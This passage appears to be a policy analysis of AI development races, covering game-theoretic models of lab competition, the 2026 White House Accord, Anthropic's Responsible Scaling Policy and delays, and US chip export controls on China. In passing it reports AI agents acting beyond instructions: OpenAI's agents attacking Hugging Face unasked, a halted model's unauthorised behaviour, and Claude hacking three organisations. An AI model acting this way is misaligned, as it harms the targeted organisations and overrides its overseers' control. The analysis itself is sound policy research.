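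A racing lab raises its expected payoff by 2.75% if it finishes a month earlier. Getting the money sooner accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and a better chance of winning the prize accounts for the other 2.5. Each of the three labs causes a third of the danger, so a delay by one lab removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three. A lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, no lab can take the prize from another by hurrying, and a delay reduces the danger from all three labs.

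Gan removes two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and the labs' disregard for part of the hazard, and the share due to the prize depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If the labs first have to count all of the hazard, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to the prize.

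This suggests that a privilege could slow several labs without removing any of them. If a grant settled who would get the prize, and the other labs accepted that as final, no lab could improve its chances by hurrying. The labs would still ignore part of the danger they cause one another. *The Suicide Region* (2025) concentrates on this second cause and calculates the minimum liability for a disaster that would make waiting worthwhile to a developer.

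Gan's figures are illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also has three leading companies. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then chose a strength for the contest that made them do so, so the calculation cannot show how strongly real labs respond to competition. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed research share.

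The benefit of the common rule depends on assumptions too. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and the labs still finish in under six years only because their computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold by the end. The benefit also depends on safety research remaining equally useful every month, even though the systems available for study improve very slowly at first. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. If politics limited the delay to 12 months, the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

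### Fewer firms with more resources

Gan also varies the number of labs. Two labs take 27.7 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five take 14.6 months and face 81%. In Gan's formula, a single lab would choose the same slow pace that all the labs would choose together, because it has no rivals whose prize it could take or whose danger it could ignore. That pace is set to protect the industry's own value, since Gan leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else.

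In these calculations, adding labs changes neither each lab's computing power nor the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Governments that merge companies or ration chips also change the resources each company has. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. They find that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to cause a disaster once somebody builds it.

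The model also has a critical market size, below which firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, this can be rational. A firm that stays out of the race would still suffer from a disaster that somebody else caused, so it might as well try to win.

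Suppose winning the race is worth 1 to a firm and a disaster is worth −10. If the firm stays out, the others have a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so its expected payoff is −3. If it joins, the risk rises to 31%, but it has a one in four chance of winning if there is no disaster, so its expected payoff is about −2.9. The firm therefore joins, although it would much prefer that nobody raced. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a company's leaders could sincerely warn about AI while building it.

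Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, because firms spend more on safety too, but above that size it increases the danger. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

This is the most direct economic argument for giving privileges to a small named group. It is also a reason to be careful about the order of policies, since subsidised computing power could be harmful until the number of firms has fallen. According to the abstract, consolidation can improve welfare "in some environments", so the model does not justify merging companies wherever a race exists. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a sufficiently cautious public project can help, even though it adds a competitor, because it offers a safer route to AGI and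 encourages private firms to be more careful.

### Restraint, sharing and the White House Accord

One lab could instead slow down by itself. If one of Gan's three labs reduces its research to the level of the common rule, the other two go from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement the rule would achieve if it bound all three. The other labs can still win the prize by hurrying, and their systems are still dangerous.

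Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments. In their model, when a firm credibly promises caution, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large compared with what the labs would have anyway, and speed up if the prize is small. Gan's main case is exactly on the border between the two, so small acts of restraint have almost no effect on rivals.

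Complete sharing would have a much larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all labs would work from the same technology and finish at the same time, so a lab could not improve its chance of winning the prize by doing more research. Its research would also increase the whole industry's speed and danger in the same proportion, so it would make the same trade-off between them that a common rule sets. In Gan's model, the labs therefore voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule.

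In the model, sharing findings reduces racing as much as removing every rival would, even though sharing is the opposite of a privileged position. Gan points out that real developers publish late, keep some findings private and cannot stop foreign competitors from reading the rest, and each of these would give developers a reason to race again. The model also leaves out misuse. Criminals could use published findings too, so full sharing might reduce racing but increase misuse.

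American companies have so far agreed to something much weaker than a common rule. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
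- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

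CNA (2026) reports that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and they will aim for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The White House's list of participants names SpaceX where the original accord had xAI.

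Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. A month's head start is worth as much to a company after an audit as before it. If the accord persuaded every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would also raise the share they use for research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%.

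The fall to 53.6% would still be a large benefit, so the argument is more about the race than the accord's value. Gan's model also has no auditors. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company might delay a release, which would slow it down without any rule on speed. The accord does less about the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's work, because it does not require companies to publish audit results. Competitors may therefore learn little about how far ahead a company is or whether it has slowed down.

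### One Western project

The models mostly support having fewer competitors. A government that acted on this would have to merge existing organisations and would still face competition from China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, Forethought research note, 2024, updated March 2025) examines this case and finds the benefits much less certain than in the models.

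A single project would remove competition between Western companies, but teams inside it could still race one another for computing power, promotion or the leadership's favour. Such rivalry would probably be milder, because a losing team keeps its employer and may benefit from the winner's work. It could still lead a team to hide a problem or skip a test. The models leave out this rivalry because they treat each firm as a single decision-maker.

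The comparison also depends on what would happen without the merger. If governments regulated the separate companies to reduce the harm from racing, a merger would add less benefit. Gan's common rule is an extreme version of this, under which three separate labs develop at the same pace as a sole holder.

Competition can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in their competitors' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. The models exclude this benefit by assumption, because spending on safety in them never wins a firm customers. The benefit is likely to be strongest for faults that customers notice, such as an assistant deleting their files. Competition offers less protection against a rare catastrophe that nobody has yet experienced.

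The effect on China is the hardest to predict. Combining all Western computing power in a single American project could speed it up and lengthen its lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal the American models, or try to obstruct the US, for example by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

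Forethought considers the overall effect of centralisation on racing with China unclear, but its best guess is that the race would intensify. It also guesses that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating so much power in one project. Forethought describes the note as rough, and it doesn't test any of these effects with data, so it is better evidence of what the models omit than of which effect would be largest.

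One Western project with one Chinese competitor resembles Gan's case of two labs, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, more than the case of a sole holder, with a 5.8% chance. The comparison is rough because Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but it suggests that most of the benefit of ending competition would depend on an agreement with China or on a lead so large that China no longer mattered.

Developers could also reduce their number without government involvement. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. OpenAI suggested that the promise might apply once the other project had a better than even chance of succeeding within two years. It is unclear whether OpenAI would still act on the promise in December 2026, and the White House Accord contains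 no similar duty.

OpenAI's promise to help a leading project could do more than one lab's restraint, because OpenAI's added staff and computing power would lengthen that project's lead. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help. A leader that slowed down expecting this help would be taking a risk, and it would still have to stay ahead of every developer that had made no such promise.

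## Whether leaders use their lead for safety

A lead makes its holder more careful only if the holder gives up some of it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this happens automatically because the leader always takes as much care as it can without losing. A real company or government has to choose to wait, and it could use that time to get further ahead instead.

Three quantities affect whether a leader delays for safety, and people often confuse them: the actual size of the lead, the size the leader believes it to be, and how much of it the leader is willing to lose. A leader that believes it is B months ahead and wants to stay at least R months ahead will delay by at most B − R months. If B is 7 and R is 5, it will delay by at most two months. If new export controls raise B to 10 and R stays at 5, the maximum rises to five months. But if the leader also raises R to 10, it will not delay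 at all, even with the controls in place.

This formula leaves out the actual lead because a holder can act only on the lead it believes it has. But a holder that overestimates its lead may wait so long that a rival overtakes it, and one that underestimates its lead will hurry unnecessarily.

### Amodei's budget for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. With current models, he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time for alignment,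 which means making AI systems behave as people intend.

Amodei thinks US companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. To keep that lead as large as possible, he backs restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

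Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months. A one-year delay would use up even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would take twice that, so the lead alone is not enough for the delay he wants. He would also need an agreement with China, which is the last of his three steps, or a much larger lead, or followers who slow down when the leader does.

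If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would slow somewhat too, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk argues that the effect on the American lead depends on the form of the slowdown. Holding finished models back for longer would probably preserve the lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing because capabilities would grow as fast as before. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would slow development itself and shrink the lead. ChinaTalk doubts they would eliminate it, since each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A company that gives up a large share of its computing power therefore falls behind by less than the share suggests.

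Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the lead in months misses the main American advantage, which is having about nine times as much computing power as China. US companies could leave half of theirs unused and still have about four and a half times as much. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because computing power can then run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack also discusses the objections that China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, and that export controls might fail. The risk that export controls fail is a reason to treat chip controls as a condition of slowing down instead of something to trade away for it.

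A government can widen a lead by slowing the follower or speeding up the leader, but only slowing the follower helps Amodei's case. If the US slows China's access to chips, American companies can wait longer without losing their lead. If it encourages them to use AI to build better AI, it adds months to the lead by speeding up the process Amodei most wants to slow. Qian lists both among the obvious ways to widen the gap.

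Amodei prefers a coordinated strategy, which he writes could give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the US lead. If everyone slows down equally, nobody's relative position changes. The leader would have to give up part of its lead to slow down only if some rivals refused.

### Why no lead seems large enough

In effect, Qian replies to Amodei that R rises whenever B does. Her contacts in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, and she thinks this is because benchmarks are only a small part of why they fear China. Many people are still reacting to DeepSeek's surprising success, and they suspect that the tests miss something or that China has another advantage that will soon speed it up.

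Qian argues that none of China's supposed advantages in AI talent, electricity or data would let it overtake the US during a slowdown. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and China lacks the advanced chips to turn the rest into useful computing power. Its surveillance system collects a great deal of raw data, but such data helps mainly with pretraining, the first stage of training. By one estimate Qian cites, pretraining will take 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, down from 67% in early 2024.

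In her view, people mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for achievements, and a few striking examples for the general picture. Her argument is persuasive about inputs, but less so about another fear she describes, that China is better at selling AI and spreading it through its economy, so the US must keep its one advantage. A government could accept every benchmark result and still worry that a rival would get more out of slightly weaker models. Such a government might reasonably want a large R, but it could also specify how large.

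Recent statements support her view that the disagreement isn't mainly about the size of the lead. In October, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan put the US lead at about six months and warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, called the lead undisputed, estimated it at six to nine months and about seven times China's computing power, and urged Americans to pull ahead. David Sacks concluded from the same range of months that every month counts. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump also said the US was ahead, and opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Measuring the lead more precisely would probably not have changed any of these positions.

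Anthropic has asked for a longer lead on different grounds. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial and warns against squandering it. In July 2026, the company called for tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. These claims are compatible, since a country can have far more computing power while its lead in models shrinks. Still, Anthropic recommended a wider lead both when it described a strong position and when it described a weakening one, which is the pattern that worries Qian. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in export controls, since they hurt its Chinese competitors.

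### Anthropic's written promise

Unusually, Anthropic has written down when it would give up part of a lead, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that under the old version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead, but it was weaker than many people thought. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

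Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An appendix contains the promises that depend on what competitors do.

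| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
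| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. Anthropic's working test for AI research is whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The first promise, that Anthropic will wait if it believes it has a significant lead, supports the favourable case for privileged positions. A grant that put the company further ahead would make it more likely that it had to wait. But Anthropic does not define a significant lead in months, and outsiders cannot check what it believes about its lead. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

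In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution in that situation, which may be the usual one. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else would soon match it. The new policy describes more openly than the old one how competition affects a company's promises, but it will probably require a delay less often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

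### What the companies held back in 2026

The largest sacrifice Anthropic claims to have made is holding back Claude Mythos. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

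A company that holds back a finished model loses sales but can still use the model in its own research. While Anthropic held back Mythos, selected organisations could also use a preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic may therefore have lost much of its commercial lead but little of its lead in capability. The delay would have helped limit misuse by outsiders, who had to wait for access, but would not have given alignment researchers more time before the next model.

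OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. About two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The halt therefore looks more like a reaction to trouble than a planned use of a lead, although the two are hard to separate. A developer with a comfortable lead would stop a model that exceeded its instructions, but a developer with no lead might do the same for fear of lawsuits or angry customers.

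Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence, because it affects development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the trained parameters that a thief would need to run it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

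Mathur reports that, besides changing a date, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay.

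Anthropic stopped voluntarily in November, with no new emergency forcing it to, but the decision was still partly a reaction to earlier incidents. In July the company had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, and in September Amodei urged every frontier developer to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. The events of the summer had changed the company's view of how much care it needed.

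Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Its October prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month before the company presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. But the prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement there would carry legal risk, as the post acknowledges. The releases don't show that the delay did Anthropic no harm, because starting pretraining late affects the next generation of models, not the current one. The post's objection that nobody outside the company can check the dates is much stronger.

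Anthropic also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead during the wait. The company wants any law that binds all frontier developers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The next table compares these delays with a three-month lead over an American rival and a nine-month lead over China, the middle of Amodei's range. It assumes each delay shortens the lead by its full length, so it overstates how much of the lead a developer loses by holding back a release or restricting one use of a model.

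| Delay | Length | Share of a three-month lead over an American rival | Share of a nine-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for capability research | 14 days | 15% | 5% |
| Postponed pretraining | 6 weeks | 46% | 15% |
| Wait that Anthropic wants the law to require | 60 to 90 days | None, if all American developers comply | 22 to 33% |
| Mythos held back | 4 months | 133% | 44% |

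Six weeks is a small part of the American lead over China but nearly half of a typical lead over another American company. Domestic competition therefore limits what Anthropic can do alone more than competition with China does. Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its American rivals have to wait too. This is consistent with Gan's result that one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

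### How to recognise a lead that someone has spent

A shrinking lead is poor evidence that the leader chose caution. The follower may have sped up, or the leader may have run into technical problems and described them as prudence. To show that a company used part of its lead for safety, an observer would need to know when it planned to start a training run, that it was technically able to start then, and what it did during the delay. The observer would also want to see a rival gain on the company during that delay.

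A year-long delay would be obvious from public benchmarks, but they are too coarse to confirm Anthropic's six-week delay. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so a six-week delay would put a developer about 1.6 points behind, which is less than OpenAI's uncertain lead over Google in May 2026.

Evaluators inside a company could check whether it uses its lead for safety. They could record the planned dates, see whether the computers and data were ready, and report whether the extra safety work changed a model. Amodei has proposed giving outside experts the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like" access implies, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who could read safety reports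 but not training schedules would be of little help in checking how a company used its lead.

Even a well-documented delay would not show that the lead caused it, because the company might have waited anyway. Showing that would require comparing decisions made with longer and shorter leads. If leaders use their lead as Amodei hopes, they should delay longer as followers fall back and less as followers catch up. This could be tested if the Chinese lag grows to nine months, as projected. Longer American delays in 2027 would support Amodei's view, while new calls for a 12-month lead would support Qian's.

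An earlier test comes in January. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if its security and alignment work is not ready. If an American rival releases a stronger model before then and Anthropic still waits, outsiders will be able to see that the delay hurt its competitive position.

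## How excluded states and companies respond

In the formal models, an excluded party can do little except take less care or wait. In practice, it can build its own version of what the holder has, copy or steal it, obstruct the holder, or stop competing and depend on the holder. It can also combine these responses, as China does by developing its own chips while renting American ones.

| Response | What makes it likely | Effect on racing |
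|---|---|---|
| Build its own | The excluded party has the skills and money, and doubts that it will ever have reliable access | Adds a competitor, often years later |
| Copy or steal | The holder sells or publishes something others can learn from, or guards it badly | Shortens the lead, usually without putting the follower in front |
| Obstruct the holder | The excluded party expects to be much weaker soon but can still do damage now | Slows the holder if it works, but may make the holder hurry or hide its work |
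| Give up | Catching up costs too much, and some supplier offers acceptable terms | Removes a competitor for as long as the access lasts |

Excluded companies have much the same options, though a company is more likely to obstruct a rival through lobbying and lawsuits than through sabotage.

### How Britain built its own bomb

During the Second World War, Britain shared its early atomic research with the United States and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full cooperation should continue after the war. The US Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, ended that cooperation by barring American officials from passing nuclear secrets to any other country. Five months later, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested its first bomb off north-western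 Australia on 3 October 1952.

The British bomb programme had begun before the Act, so the Act did not start it. In *Independence and Deterrence*, the programme's official historian, Margaret Gowing (1974), records that the prime minister, Clement Attlee, was already arguing in August 1945 that only the threat of an atomic bomb on an enemy's city could protect London from one. His military chiefs soon asked for a British stock of bombs, and in December 1945 ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium for them. Gowing calls the eventual decision "fundamentalist and almost instinctive". British leaders assumed that a great power must own every major new weapon, whatever its allies did.

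Exclusion strengthened the case for a British bomb. In October 1946, ministers worried about the cost were close to rejecting a uranium enrichment plant when the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived and changed their minds. An official who was there recalled Bevin complaining about how the American secretary of state had just spoken to him, and insisting on a bomb with a British flag on it. In January 1947, Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. He was partly concerned with status, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had also left Britain with no legal way to get American help.

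When the US stopped sharing nuclear weapons research with Britain in 1946, it also closed off a cheaper alternative to a fully independent British programme. In 1949 the US and Britain discussed a joint programme in which the US would make most of the weapons and Britain would receive some. The talks collapsed after Britain arrested one of its own scientists, Klaus Fuchs, as a Soviet spy in early 1950. If sharing had continued from 1946, Britain would probably still have wanted its own bomb, but it might have settled for a smaller programme. Exclusion therefore seems to explain the scale and cost of the British programme better than it explains the decision to start one.

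The British programme hardly affected how fast the Americans worked, because the Americans were worried about the Soviet Union, but it made the British less careful. By 1957 Britain was hurrying to test a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban, partly in the hope of persuading the US to share nuclear information again. In *Windscale 1957*, the historian Lorna Arnold (1992) connects this pressure with a reactor fire that October, which spread radioactive material across England. The operators had changed what they put into the reactor to make more bomb material, which reduced its margin of safety.

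In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the US could share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified. A condition like this encourages racing, because an excluded ally can regain access only by first building what the holder refused to share.

Britain also had scientists who had helped make the first atomic bombs. Most excluded parties start with less knowledge, which is one reason they copy. Distillation makes it unusually easy to partly copy modern AI.

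### What the US sells to China

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, it partly relaxed this policy by approving sales of Nvidia's H200. The Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which still could not be sold to China.

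Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on these exports. They must not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers. Independent testers in the US must check the chips, and the US government collects a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the country.

China received far fewer chips than the US approved. By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but they were listed in the records as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that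 they held back after guidance from their own government. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of H200s and related licensed products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. But around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without explaining why.

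Beijing was therefore turning away computing power that its developers lacked. It wants them to buy Chinese processors, and it reportedly worries that the American chips contain hidden vulnerabilities. If it expects the US to cut it off again, refusing makes sense, because buying H200s would take sales from the domestic chipmakers it would then need. The refusal might also be a bargaining tactic, and it does less harm to Chinese AI development while companies can rent better chips elsewhere. Still, it suggests that an excluded state may keep building its own chips even after the state that cut it off offers to sell again.

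Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent access to them in data centres abroad. The US has now restricted this. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

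Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure the effect. They also have reason to worry about past rentals, because the Commerce Department claims that rentals to Chinese customers have been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

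### Whether the controls slowed China

Supporters and critics of export controls can both cite large numbers. 80,000 Hours collected all the figures below from other researchers and news reports.

| Route to computing power or ability | Sign that controls hold China back | Sign that China gets round them |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | The US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power, and only 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory | Huawei fills the gap with stockpiles, smuggled memory and slower substitutes |
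| Buying chips | Nvidia's best chips remain off limits | Chinese firms bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just below the limits |
| Smuggling | Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia required export permits | One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips |
| Renting | Companies must work abroad and depend on foreign data centres | Tencent and ByteDance use top Nvidia chips this way |
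| Distillation | On computing power alone, China would be about 13 months behind | Its models are only about six and a half months behind |

The left-hand column gives good evidence that China would have more computing power without the controls. The US and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2019, and US rules have blocked sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. Chinese companies would not need to go to so much trouble if the machines and memory were easy to replace.

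The 13-month figure reflects China's whole shortage of computing power, whatever the cause, so it does not isolate the effect of the controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. A fair estimate would compare China's computing power with what it would have had under free trade, and none of these figures does that.

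The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that copying through distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese AI, equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at 16 times China's, or four doublings. If that advantage is worth a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so it would cut the lead by six and a half months, to roughly its actual length.

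The estimates may match only because they share assumptions. Parrack puts the American advantage at ninefold, which implies a lag of about ten months at the same rate per doubling. Copying would then explain only about four months of catching up. Either way, copying matters, and it happens on a large scale. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months.

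Chinese developers' efficiency gains are harder to attribute to the chip export controls. DeepSeek claimed to have trained its breakthrough model for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to economise, but so does a shortage of money. When a Chinese company publishes an efficient method, American companies can run it on many more chips. Efficiency gains help the excluded party stay ahead of smaller competitors, but they shorten the privileged party's lead only if that party cannot use them as well.

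The two readings are partly compatible, because controls on making chips have been effective, while controls on using them had a large gap until a new rule in November. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, but the estimate was presumably made without knowledge of how well the new rule would work. If the US closes the remaining routes, China's lag could grow towards 13 months.

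The effect on racing depends on which route China uses. A developer that relies on distillation cannot easily get ahead of the model it copies, but it acquires abilities before doing the research that produced them. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, it may deploy technology at the limit of its own knowledge, where accidents are most likely. Stealing a model's weights would be worse, because the thief could run the original immediately, without the developer's monitoring.

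Closing these routes would remove that danger only if China could then no longer compete. It could instead persuade Beijing to spend more on chips, espionage or both. China's refusal of the H200s shows that it is willing to accept slower progress now for independence later, so tighter controls might give the US a lead of several years but then leave it with a competitor over which it has no leverage.

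### Allies lose access

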